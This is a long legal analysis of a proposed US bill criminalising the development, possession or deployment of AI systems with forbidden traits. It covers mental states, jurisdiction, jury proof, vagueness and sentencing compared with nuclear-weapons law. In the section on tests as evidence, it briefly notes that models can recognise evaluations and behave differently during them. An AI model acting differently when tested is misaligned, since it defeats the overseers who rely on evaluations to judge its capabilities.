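**A chief executive who approves a training run after a warning.** The company's safety team sends her a memo recommending a delay. A smaller version of the planned model has already completed several research projects with little help, and the team estimates a 70% chance that the full model could do the whole job. She reads the memo but approves the run because a competitor is about to release a similar model.

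Her part in the crime is easy to prove, because ordering the training counts as taking part in it, even though she wrote none of the code. The memo would be strong evidence that she knew about the risk, and most juries would find a 70% risk substantial. She would have to argue that the risk was justified, but fear of losing to a competitor is a weak justification for risking a crime. Her case would be better if a second team had found serious mistakes in the memo, or if she had ordered regular tests during training and a halt at the first sign of the trait.

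Liability also depends on chance. If the model had turned out to have no forbidden trait, she would not have committed the completed offence, however reckless her decision was. A charge of attempt would probably fail too, because it normally requires an intention to commit the crime. Two executives could therefore make the same decision on the same evidence, and only the one whose model became more capable would face prison.

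**An engineer who writes part of the code** may well have done a forbidden act, because his software moves data between chips during training and so helps to develop the model. But he has never seen the safety memo and knows nothing about the test results, so he was unaware of the risk and therefore not reckless. A general belief that advanced AI could be dangerous should not make him reckless, because prosecutors would need to show that he was aware of a substantial risk that this particular model would have a forbidden trait.

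His position changes if a colleague shows him the memo and he keeps working, because he then knows what the chief executive knows. He can't stop the run, but recklessness depends on awareness and conduct, and following a superior's instructions is not a general defence to a federal crime. A jury might still find that staying in his job was not a gross deviation from how a reasonable engineer would behave, especially if he reported his concerns.

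The safety team is more exposed to prosecution, because its memo proves that its members knew of the risk. If they then helped with the training, such as by improving the model's performance between tests, prosecutors could use their warning against them. In practice they would be more useful as witnesses against the chief executive, and prosecutors could offer them immunity. But people who can't count on immunity have a reason not to write the memo. A clause protecting employees who report a risk would remove much of that incentive.

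**An investor** at a venture capital fund approves putting $50 million into the company a year before the model exists. He funded the model's development, at least on a broad reading of the word. His liability depends on what he knew when he sent the money. A pitch about business software would give him little reason to expect a forbidden system, but a plan to replace the company's researchers with AI would practically describe the forbidden trait.

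Investors often pay in stages, and each payment would be a separate act. If the partner received the safety memo as a member of the company's board and then released another $20 million, the second payment would be much riskier for him than the first. People who buy the company's shares on a stock exchange, however, normally pay the previous owner, so their money does not directly fund anything the company builds.

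A private user might have downloaded a free model before the ban and now use it on her own computer to summarise articles. She possesses the weights, so her liability depends on what she knows about them. If she has never read anything about the model's abilities in AI research, she is not reckless. But developers often publish test results with the weights. If she had read that the model could complete research projects on its own, she would have trouble claiming she was unaware of the risk.

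The government could make such cases easier to prove by publishing a list of forbidden models. Someone who saw their model on the list and kept the file would find it hard to dispute their mental state. If a defendant said they had never seen the list, prosecutors would need evidence such as a warning email the defendant had opened.

### Whether recklessness should be enough

Reason counts the bill's coverage of reckless violations among its main problems. The worry is greatest for ordinary staff. A large training run takes hundreds of people, many of whom follow test results closely. They might see the same risk as the chief executive but have no power to stop the run. A rule that treats both alike could lead engineers to leave the industry or avoid learning what their models can do.

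Supporters can reply that requiring proof of knowledge would reward executives for avoiding it. An executive could tell the safety team not to send memos, or could postpone the tests until after training. These tactics would be less useful under a recklessness standard, because an executive who already saw a serious risk could not escape liability by declining to confirm it.

The reply has some force, but the law already deals with the most blatant version of this behaviour. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court treated this wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. It was a civil patent case, but the Court took the rule from criminal law. Under the rule, a person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming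 it. An executive who bans safety memos because he expects bad news would probably meet both conditions. One who sees a moderate risk and never orders a test would not, and the main practical effect of the recklessness standard is to cover him.

Raising the standard to knowledge might protect ordinary staff less than it seems. As Reason points out, the sponsors said in their September press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If a court agreed that current models already have the first forbidden trait, people who work on their successors could be practically certain that the new models would have it too. That certainty would count as knowledge, so a ban on knowing violations would still cover them.

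Congress could better protect employees who don't make the decisions by applying the recklessness standard only to people with the authority to approve or stop a training run, and requiring intent for everyone else. Executives could still go to prison for recklessness, but an engineer who only maintains the data software could not. The rule on policymakers could help if it narrows the offence for other employees instead of just adding a duty for their bosses.

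Some AI company employees support the bill even though they are among the people with the most to lose from a broad rule. Those whose endorsements Cappelletti reported backed the ban as a whole, but in their published statements they did not mention the prison term or the mental state needed for a conviction.

### Developers abroad

American criminal law is presumed not to apply abroad, so the bill would almost certainly not cover a Chinese engineer who trains a forbidden model in China for a Chinese company unless Congress said otherwise. Congress has done so in other laws, such as the federal ban on biological weapons, which explicitly applies to offences committed abroad by or against Americans. A similar clause in S. 5493 would cover an American researcher who moved to Singapore to keep building a forbidden system.

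Work that crosses the border is harder to classify. If an engineer in London writes code that trains a model in an American data centre, prosecutors could argue that the offence is domestic because the training takes place in the United States. They could argue the same about a foreign company that sells Americans access to a forbidden model, since it would be deploying the model to customers in the United States. Americans who download the weights of a foreign model would be the simplest case, because they would possess the weights in the United States.

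Even with jurisdiction, the government would need to get the defendant into an American courtroom. China has no extradition treaty with the United States. Britain has one, but like most such treaties, it generally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so a British court would probably refuse to extradite the London engineer unless Britain had a similar ban.

A foreign developer who travelled could be arrested, but would often be protected from extradition in a third country. Extradition usually requires the alleged conduct to be a crime in both countries, and few countries would have an equivalent offence for training an AI model. In 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at Vancouver airport at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran.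 Before the extradition case could go ahead, a Canadian judge had to decide whether the alleged conduct would have been a crime in Canada, and ruled that it would have been fraud.

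## How a violation would be proved

Inside the United States, the hardest part of a case would usually be proving what a model can do, because a model's abilities vary with its instructions, tools and computing time. Experts who have studied the same confidential data already disagree about how capable current models are at AI research.

### From suspicion to charge

The first sign of a violation might come from a company's own plans. Developers would have to submit these to the new department before building an advanced system, so investigators could compare the plans with what the company built. Lying in a plan would already be a crime under the general federal law on false statements, which allows up to five years in prison.

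Under the September 3 *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the agency would also have to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" for dangerous capabilities. Roll Call's account of the introduced text mentions the plans and approvals but not inspections, whistleblower protections or subpoenas (orders to testify or hand over documents). An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, so how much the department could discover on its own would depend on the wording of S. 5493.

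The Fourth Amendment would limit any power to inspect. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police read hotel guest registers on demand, because it gave hotel owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied. The Court makes exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing. The department could argue that building AI under a federal charter belongs in that group. If judges disagreed, inspectors would need the company's consent, a warrant, or a subpoena that the company could contest.

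Employees will often know about a forbidden ability before any inspector does. Under existing federal law, retaliating against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence is a crime punishable by up to 10 years in prison. That law would automatically cover reports about the new crimes. But it doesn't protect an engineer who goes to a journalist, and it doesn't give a sacked engineer the right to sue for the lost job. A whistleblower clause in the bill would have to fill those gaps.

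The Department of Justice, rather than the Department of Artificial Intelligence, would probably bring any criminal cases, because existing law reserves federal prosecutions for the Justice Department unless Congress provides otherwise. Other regulators, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, refer suspected crimes to Justice Department prosecutors, who can decline a case or open one without a referral. An administration that disliked the ban could therefore choose not to charge anyone under it.

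A grand jury could demand far more evidence than the public has seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up research at a leading company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers, but that reason would not defeat a grand jury subpoena. The company also could not withhold the documents as incriminating, because corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination.

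### What the jury would decide

Suppose prosecutors charge a research director with developing a system that has the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The jury would have to find that the director helped to develop the system, that it had this capacity at the time, and that the director was at least reckless about it. It would not have to find that the system had harmed anyone.

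If an indictment alleged several traits, seven jurors might believe only that the model could automate research, and the other five only that it could hack computers. All twelve would think the model illegal, but they might not be able to convict. In *Richardson v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that jurors in a drug case had to agree on which specific violations made up a "continuing series". But in *Schad v. Arizona* (1991), it had upheld a murder conviction even though jurors might have disagreed about whether the killing was planned or happened during a robbery. A careful prosecutor would charge each trait separately.

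The department might test a model and formally declare that it had a forbidden trait, but this finding could not bind the jury in a criminal trial. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), a judge had told jurors that the defendant's false statements on federal loan documents were "material", meaning important enough to matter. The Supreme Court held that the jury had to decide this for itself because materiality was an element of the crime. A model's forbidden trait would be an element too. The rules of evidence also generally stop prosecutors from using an agency's investigative findings against a defendant as a public record, so the department's testers would have to testify and answer the defence's questions.

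A rule issued in advance could do much more by setting a definition that the jury would have to accept. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban new drugs by order. If Congress gave the department a similar power, the department could define the research trait as, for example, completing 80% of a published set of research projects without help. The jury would then decide only whether the model met that definition. A defendant could still ask the judge to strike down the rule for going beyond the statute.

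### Tests as evidence

A successful test is stronger evidence than a failed one. A model that produces a sound result on a research project set by a government expert, without cheating or hidden help, has the ability. A model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or more computing time. Prosecutors would also have to show that the ability existed when the defendant acted. A model that cannot do research in January might be able to in June, after someone writes better software around it, so investigators would need to preserve that software as well as the model's weights.

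Reason and Roll Call describe the ban as covering systems that "display" a trait. If the bill uses that verb, a defendant could argue that an ability doesn't count until someone has seen it. But the research trait refers to a "capacity", which normally includes abilities nobody has used yet.

Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, which weakens test results as evidence. Many tests have also become too easy. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic reported in August that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer registered improvements. If two models both score 98%, a jury can't tell from the scores whether one is much better at research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder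 to measure.

Harder tests exist, but people often have to grade them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A defence lawyer would use such results to show that a model lacks the judgment research requires. A prosecutor could answer that much useful research involves neither task.

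The judge would first decide whether the jury could hear the expert. Under the federal rules, the side calling an expert must show that the expert's methods are more likely than not reliable. Judges often ask whether a method has a known error rate and whether other experts accept it, and a test invented three months earlier may not meet either criterion.

Opposing lawyers would also look for bias. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but one member of its team had discussed a job there and declined an offer (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

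### Whether a model can "automate" research

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had achieved an "automated research intern". A prosecutor would show that phrase to a jury. The company defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

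In a second post in November, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely with the type of work. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished models.

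The 46% figure covers tasks of one length, and researchers probably hand over the tasks they think an agent can manage, so it doesn't mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. A full project also involves many steps. If it needed five such tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, an agent would complete all five about 2% of the time (0.46^5 ≈ 0.02). Even at 79% per task, it would succeed only 31% of the time. These numbers are probably too low, because real agents can notice mistakes and try again, but they show how an agent can be good at single tasks and still need a person to complete a project.

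Whether OpenAI's agents "automate" research therefore depends on how much of it a system must do alone. They clearly qualify if one task is enough, but the published evidence suggests they do not if the word means the whole process. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training at Anthropic, though researchers there had seen "signs of life".

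The rest of the phrase favours the stricter reading. A model that greatly accelerates research usually does so by taking over some of its steps. If taking over a single step already counted as automating research, the words "or greatly accelerate" would add almost nothing, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. Prosecutors could reply that some models speed up research without taking over any step, for instance by suggesting better ideas. The defence has the better argument, especially since the rule of lenity resolves ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

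### Whether it can "greatly accelerate" research

Prosecutors might find acceleration easier to prove, because they would not have to show that a model can work alone. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data before estimating that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The results vary with the method:

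| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Only part of this speed-up counts under the bill, because the trait concerns what AI contributes. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic went from a speed of 1 to a speed of 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase:

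speed due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

Applying the same share to METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.6. A jury might well consider 2.6 great but not 1.2. METR also called the 80% figure substantially uncertain.

The estimate would have other problems in court. It measures how fast benchmark scores rise, which is not quite the same as how fast research proceeds. It covers everything Anthropic's staff did with AI over a year, while a criminal charge would concern one system. It also compares Anthropic with its own past, when its researchers already had some help from AI. A comparison with researchers who had no AI would give a different number, and the phrase "greatly accelerate" leaves unclear which comparison to make.

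Anthropic has also estimated the speed-up from AI, and its public risk report in August put it at less than double. The private version gave a central estimate of just under double, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be more than double. METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times from one leading indicator. These estimates don't prove that the speed-up is "great", but a manager who read the private version and then approved a stronger model would struggle to deny having seen the risk.

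Even careful experts may disagree about such evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Plausibility falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a defence lawyer would argue that a jury could not be sure of something specialists were unsure about.

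Other figures are less dramatic than they look. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer produced per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If prosecutors showed a jury the eightfold rise, the defense would probably cite that caveat.

### Whether today's models would already be illegal

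Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies are developing now. The argument relies on the sponsors' September press release, which says current models have the first forbidden trait. Reason interprets the word "automate" as enough to make those models illegal, even if the doubling METR estimates doesn't count as "greatly" accelerating research.

The press release would have little direct value in court. It is not part of the law, and judges give such statements little weight when they interpret a statute. It is not evidence about any particular model, so prosecutors would still need tests and experts. Reason's point about "automate" holds only if doing part of the research is enough, which the rest of the phrase makes doubtful.

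The sponsors could also point to the bill's structure, since they want the department to grant charters for advanced AI after the pause. A court would hesitate to read the permanent ban as covering every advanced system, because the department would then have almost nothing to permit. But the charters would still have some use even if the strongest current models were illegal, because the threshold of 10^25 operations is low enough to cover older and weaker models too.

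Casar's public remarks don't settle the matter. He told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the pause does cover only large ones, but Reason's objection concerns the ban, which has no minimum size. In his November interview on NPR's *Machine Gods* podcast, he offered the September bill as a model for a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), but said that "we cannot just allow RSI to go unabated" until there is better control. That describes a temporary limit, while the September bill would permanently outlaw the research trait.

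Other traits could make current models illegal even if the research trait does not. Roll Call reports that the bill's list of traits includes the capacity to deceive humans. A chatbot that can bluff at poker has that capacity in the ordinary sense. Unless the bill defines deception narrowly, the capacity to deceive would be much easier to prove than the capacity to automate research, and it would cover far more models.

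Reason is probably right that a prosecutor could bring a case against the developer of a leading current model if the bill became law. A conviction based on the research trait would be much less certain on the public evidence, but that could change quickly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

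### Whether the wording is too vague

A defendant could also challenge the law itself as too vague. The Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids criminal laws so unclear that ordinary people can't tell what they prohibit, or that officials can enforce them however they like.

The leading modern case is *Johnson v. United States* (2015), which concerned another clause of the sentencing law at issue in *Borden*. Samuel Johnson got 15 years for possessing a gun illegally because a court counted his earlier possession of a short-barrelled shotgun as a violent felony. The clause covered any crime with "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". To apply it, judges had to imagine how someone would ordinarily commit the crime and then decide whether the risk was serious enough. The Supreme Court struck the clause down because judges had no reliable way to do either.

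The words "could lead to" would be highly vulnerable to legal challenge if prosecutors had to prove them separately. A jury would have to decide whether superintelligence might develop from a given system. The phrase sets no minimum probability or time limit, and almost any advance in computing could eventually lead to superintelligence. But if the phrase only explains why Congress chose the six traits, no jury would have to apply it, and the objection would mostly disappear.

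"Greatly" is easier to defend. In *Johnson*, the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. A jury could likewise apply "greatly" to a measured speed-up at a real company. The word "capacity" makes this harder because it may lead the jury to imagine what a model could achieve for other users. The same model might triple the output of a small start-up but barely help a large laboratory that is short of chips.

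Uncertain measurements alone would not make the law vague. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court distinguished between a fact that is hard to prove and a law that leaves unclear which fact must be proved. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is partly a problem of proof, but better data would not settle whether a speed-up of 1.8 is "great", because that depends on what the law means.

Supporters of the bill have argued that vague boundaries are normal. Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for the point that laws often regulate categories that need expert interpretation. Federal drug law, for example, bans chemicals that are "substantially similar" to certain illegal drugs, and chemists regularly disagree in court about which ones qualify. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected the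 argument that this law was too vague, partly because prosecutors had to prove what the defendant knew.

That defence would be weaker for S. 5493, because the bill covers people who were only reckless. Even so, a court would probably try to read the law narrowly before striking any of it down. The department could make the wording less vague by setting a numerical threshold, such as a doubling of research speed on a specified test. If a judge still found "greatly accelerate" too vague, the ban on systems that can "automate" research might survive without it.

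### Models that exist when the law takes effect

The ban on retroactive punishment would protect past development but not continued possession. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), a Georgia man had bought liquor legally before the state banned possessing it. When a sheriff seized the bottles, the man argued that the ban was an ex post facto law. The Supreme Court disagreed because the law punished him for keeping the liquor after the ban, not for buying it earlier. The same reasoning would apply to a company that kept a forbidden model on its servers. Continuing to sell access to the model would be a new act of deployment.

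Prosecutors could use evidence from before the law took effect. A test report from 2026 could help prove that a model had a forbidden trait in 2027, and an email about the report could show that a manager knew about the trait. The Constitution forbids punishing the earlier conduct but doesn't stop a jury from hearing about it. If the department later expanded the definition of a trait, the new definition could apply only to what people did after it took effect.

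It is unclear whether the bill has a grace period. Past federal gun bans have treated existing owners in different ways. When Congress banned civilians from possessing machine guns in 1986, it exempted guns that people already owned lawfully. A similar exemption here would let companies keep the strongest existing models, which would defeat much of the bill's purpose. The government's 2018 ban on bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire faster, instead gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them over. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in 2024 for reasons unrelated to the deadline.

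If a company could retrain a model instead of destroying it, as the September 3 summary suggested, the company would still possess the forbidden system during the retraining and might have to develop it further to make it lawful. A law that set a deadline for AI models would therefore have to permit both possession and development for a limited time.

A company that found a forbidden trait in one of its models on the day the law took effect could commit a crime by keeping the model, but deleting it could also be risky. The weights might be the best evidence in an investigation, and destroying records to obstruct an investigation is a federal crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The company would need a legal way to report the model and preserve it.

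## What a 20-year maximum means, and the comparison with nuclear weapons

If a jury convicted someone, a judge would choose the sentence, which would probably be well below 20 years. The one-page summary from Sanders and Casar includes no minimum sentence, so probation would be possible if the introduced text has none either.

### How a judge would choose the sentence

Federal law sorts felonies into five classes by maximum prison term. A maximum of at least 10 but less than 25 years makes a crime a Class C felony, the third most serious class, unless the statute assigns another. Judges can give probation for a Class C felony but not for the two more serious classes. If the Act's maximum were 25 years, everyone convicted would have to spend some time in prison. For a Class C felony, a judge can also add up to three years of supervised release after prison, during which the person must obey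 the court's conditions or risk going back.

A person sentenced to the full 20 years would serve most of it, because Congress abolished parole for federal crimes committed since November 1987. Prisoners can earn up to 54 days off for good conduct for each year of their sentence. On a 20-year term that comes to 1,080 days, which leaves about 17 years. Some prisoners can shorten their time further by completing approved programmes.

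The September 3 summary mentions no fine for individuals, but general federal law allows one for every felony. The limit is $250,000 or twice what anyone gained or lost from the crime, whichever is greater. If a company made $30 million by selling access to a forbidden system, its chief executive, if convicted, could be fined up to $60 million. Prosecutors would have to prove the $30 million to the jury, because the Supreme Court held in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012) that juries must find any fact that raises the maximum fine.

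Within these limits, judges start from the federal sentencing guidelines. The United States Sentencing Commission, an agency within the judicial branch, gives each type of crime a base level. The judge adds or subtracts levels for facts such as the defendant's role in the crime, and a table converts the final level and the defendant's criminal record into a sentencing range in months. Since *United States v. Booker* (2005), these ranges have been advisory. In recent years, fewer than half of federal sentences have fallen within them, and most of the rest have been lower.

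No sentencing guideline exists for building a forbidden AI system. Congress could tell the Sentencing Commission to write one, but the commission normally sends its changes to Congress by 1 May, and they take effect that November unless Congress blocks them. Until then, a judge would use the guideline for the most similar crime. If no crime was similar enough, the judge would apply the general aims of sentencing law, which include deterring others and avoiding unjustified differences between similar defendants. The first few defendants could therefore get very different sentences for similar conduct.

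The table below shows how much the sentencing range depends on the comparison a judge picks. The ranges are for a first offender convicted at trial, before most adjustments. The last column adds the four levels that the guidelines prescribe for someone who led a crime with at least five participants.

| Most similar crime | Ordinary participant | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Evading lesser export controls | 15–21 months | 27–33 months |
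| Evading national security export controls | 63–78 months | 97–121 months |
| Unlawful activity with nuclear material or weapons | 78–97 months | 121–151 months |

A chief executive who ordered a forbidden training run might thus start at 8 to 10 years if the judge used the guideline for national security export controls. A guilty plea would usually reduce that to 6 or 7 years. Someone who meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country could realistically get the full 20 years, because the nuclear guideline starts at 30 years for people with that intent and the statutory maximum would cut it to 20.

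A defendant could also get more than 20 years in total. Developing, possessing and deploying the same system might be three separate counts, and a judge can order sentences to run one after another. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, got 25 years in 2024 on seven counts, none of which had a maximum above 20 years. Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos, got 11 years and 3 months on four counts that each had a 20-year maximum.

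### Whether the term matches the nuclear penalties

The sponsors' summary justifies the 20-year maximum by calling it "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons", and Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* repeated the comparison in its headline. The comparison is wrong for a person who actually develops a nuclear weapon.

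The main ban on atomic weapons, *42 USC 2122*, applies to anyone "inside or outside of the United States" who knowingly takes part in developing one, or who makes or possesses one. Title 42 sets the penalty at 25 years to life in prison, with a fine of up to $2 million. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same prison term. The minimum sentence for the nuclear crime is therefore five years longer than the maximum for the AI crime. The U.S. Code also sets a minimum of 30 years for using or threatening to use a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and requires life imprisonment if anyone dies.

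The sponsors' figure would have been more accurate in the 1950s. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a person who broke the weapons ban faced up to five years in prison. If they intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, the maximum was 20 years, unless the jury recommended life imprisonment or death. In 1969 Congress doubled the ordinary maximum to ten years and replaced the 20-year option with "any term of years". Congress added the 25-year minimum in 2004, when it rewrote many of the laws on weapons of mass destruction after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

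Other nuclear crimes do have a 20-year maximum. The closest match is 18 USC 832, which punishes anyone who wilfully participates in a "foreign terrorist power's" nuclear weapons programme or knowingly gives it material support. That phrase covers terrorist organisations and states that the US government has formally designated. The sponsors probably had this provision in mind, and the words "related to" in their summary are broad enough to include it. But it covers people who help someone else's programme, while an American who secretly built a bomb at home would face the 25-year minimum.

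Section 831, the adjacent section of the criminal code, sets the same 20-year maximum for several crimes involving nuclear material, such as unlawfully possessing plutonium in circumstances likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The maximum rises to life if the offender knowingly causes a death. Takeshi Ebisawa, whom prosecutors described as a leader in the Japanese yakuza, pleaded guilty in January 2025 to trafficking nuclear material from Myanmar, a charge with a 20-year maximum.

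A third law covers conduct even closer to what an AI model might do. It sets a penalty of up to 20 years for teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that they intend to use it for a violent federal crime. Roll Call reports that one of the bill's precursor traits is the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A company that deployed a model with that trait would make similar help available, though it might not know who was using it.

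| Conduct | Required mental state | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| Helping a terrorist power's nuclear programme | Wilfulness or knowledge | Up to 20 years |
| Unlawfully possessing nuclear material in dangerous circumstances | Intent to possess it | Up to 20 years; life if the offender knowingly kills |
| Teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction | Intent that it be used in a violent crime, or knowledge that the student plans to | Up to 20 years |
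| Running a reactor without a licence | Wilfulness | Up to 10 years; life with intent to injure the US or help a foreign nation |
| Building a forbidden AI system | At least recklessness | Up to 20 years |

The last nuclear entry, from another part of the U.S. Code, is the natural model for the bill's charters because both concern a dangerous but lawful activity that needs federal permission. Nuclear law sets much lower penalties for operating without a license than for making a bomb. The September 3 summary makes no such distinction between breaking the pause and building a superintelligence. A scheme closer to the nuclear one would set the highest penalties for building superintelligence, lower ones for building systems with a precursor trait, and the lowest for licensing breaches.

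The comparison is more favorable to the sponsors in another respect. Reason objects that the bill bans systems "for what they could do rather than the harm they have done". The atomic weapons ban does the same, since building a bomb is a crime even if it is never used, and few people would want the ban to apply only after an explosion.

Under nuclear law, a device counts as an atomic weapon only if its principal purpose is to be a weapon or to develop one, so a power station can legally contain more than enough plutonium for a bomb. The traits in the bill depend on what an AI system can do, whatever its maker's purpose. A conviction under the nuclear ban also requires knowledge, while recklessness is enough under the bill. The bill could therefore convict a wider range of people than nuclear law, although its sentences are milder.

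Actual sentences for nuclear crimes short of building a weapon have often been modest. Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, an engineer who recruited American experts without the required US authorisation to help a Chinese state company produce nuclear material, got two years in 2017 after pleading guilty. Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former Los Alamos physicist, told an undercover agent posing as a Venezuelan official that he could help Venezuela build a bomb. He pleaded guilty to passing on secret weapons data and got five years.

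### Twenty years in trade law and in other AI bills

Twenty years is a common maximum sentence in federal law. It applies to wire fraud, many forms of money laundering, and wilful violations of export controls and most economic sanctions. For the export control and sanctions violations, individuals can also face a criminal fine of up to $1 million.

Export controls are the most useful comparison for AI because they already cover the industry's most advanced chips. Violating them is a crime only if the person acts wilfully, which means knowing that their conduct is unlawful, though not necessarily which law it breaks. A salesman who ships restricted chips to China honestly believing he needs no licence has therefore not committed the crime. Under the recklessness standard in the Sanders–Casar bill, such a belief would not be a defence.

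In January 2025, more than a year and a half before Sanders, Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri proposed the same prison term in a bill to cut American AI off from China. The bill's text, published by the U.S. Congress, would ban exports of AI technology to China from 180 days after enactment and apply the criminal penalties of export-control law to anyone who "willfully" broke the ban. CoinGeek gave those penalties as up to 20 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million, or both. The bill also covered imports, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just become famous for its chatbot, so some of the coverage focused on ordinary users. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face $1M Fine or 20 Years in Prison* mentioned the risk of downloading DeepSeek's app in its headline. It also quoted Ben Brooks, a research fellow at Harvard, who called the bill "easily the most aggressive legislative action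 on AI" so far.

Hawley took a different approach eight months later in a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would make developers of advanced AI join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused, or that released a system without taking part, would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation but would not face a prison term. The bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company, so a developer that kept a system for its own use would not be deploying it.

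Six months before he proposed a 20-year maximum sentence, Sanders introduced a bill with no stated punishment. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced on 25 March, would stop work on new or upgraded AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect workers and the public. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, carry out inspections and make future permits depend on compliance. If a company kept building, the government would probably have to ask a court to order it to stop, and could seek penalties for contempt if the company ignored the order.

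| Measure | Status | Maximum prison term | Financial penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar superintelligence ban | Bill | 20 years | None specified in the September 3 summary |
| Hawley's bill on AI and China | Bill | 20 years, if wilful | Up to $1 million |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Bill | None | At least $1 million a day |
| Sanders's data-centre moratorium | Bill | None | None |
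| California's SB 53 | In force | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The two state laws mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and their penalties are civil. A company that filed a false report would face a fine, though its staff could face charges under other laws, such as fraud laws.

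### The case for prison

Fines of this size mean little to the largest developers. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Even the Hawley–Blumenthal fine, at its minimum of $365 million a year, would be less than 2% of that revenue. A company could reasonably treat the fine as a cost of doing business if it expected the forbidden system to earn more.

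Congress could set much larger fines. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. But a company can't pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1985 that this is one of the main reasons to have prison, because the threat of losing one's wealth is too weak a deterrent when the possible harm is much greater than that wealth. Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call, and no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

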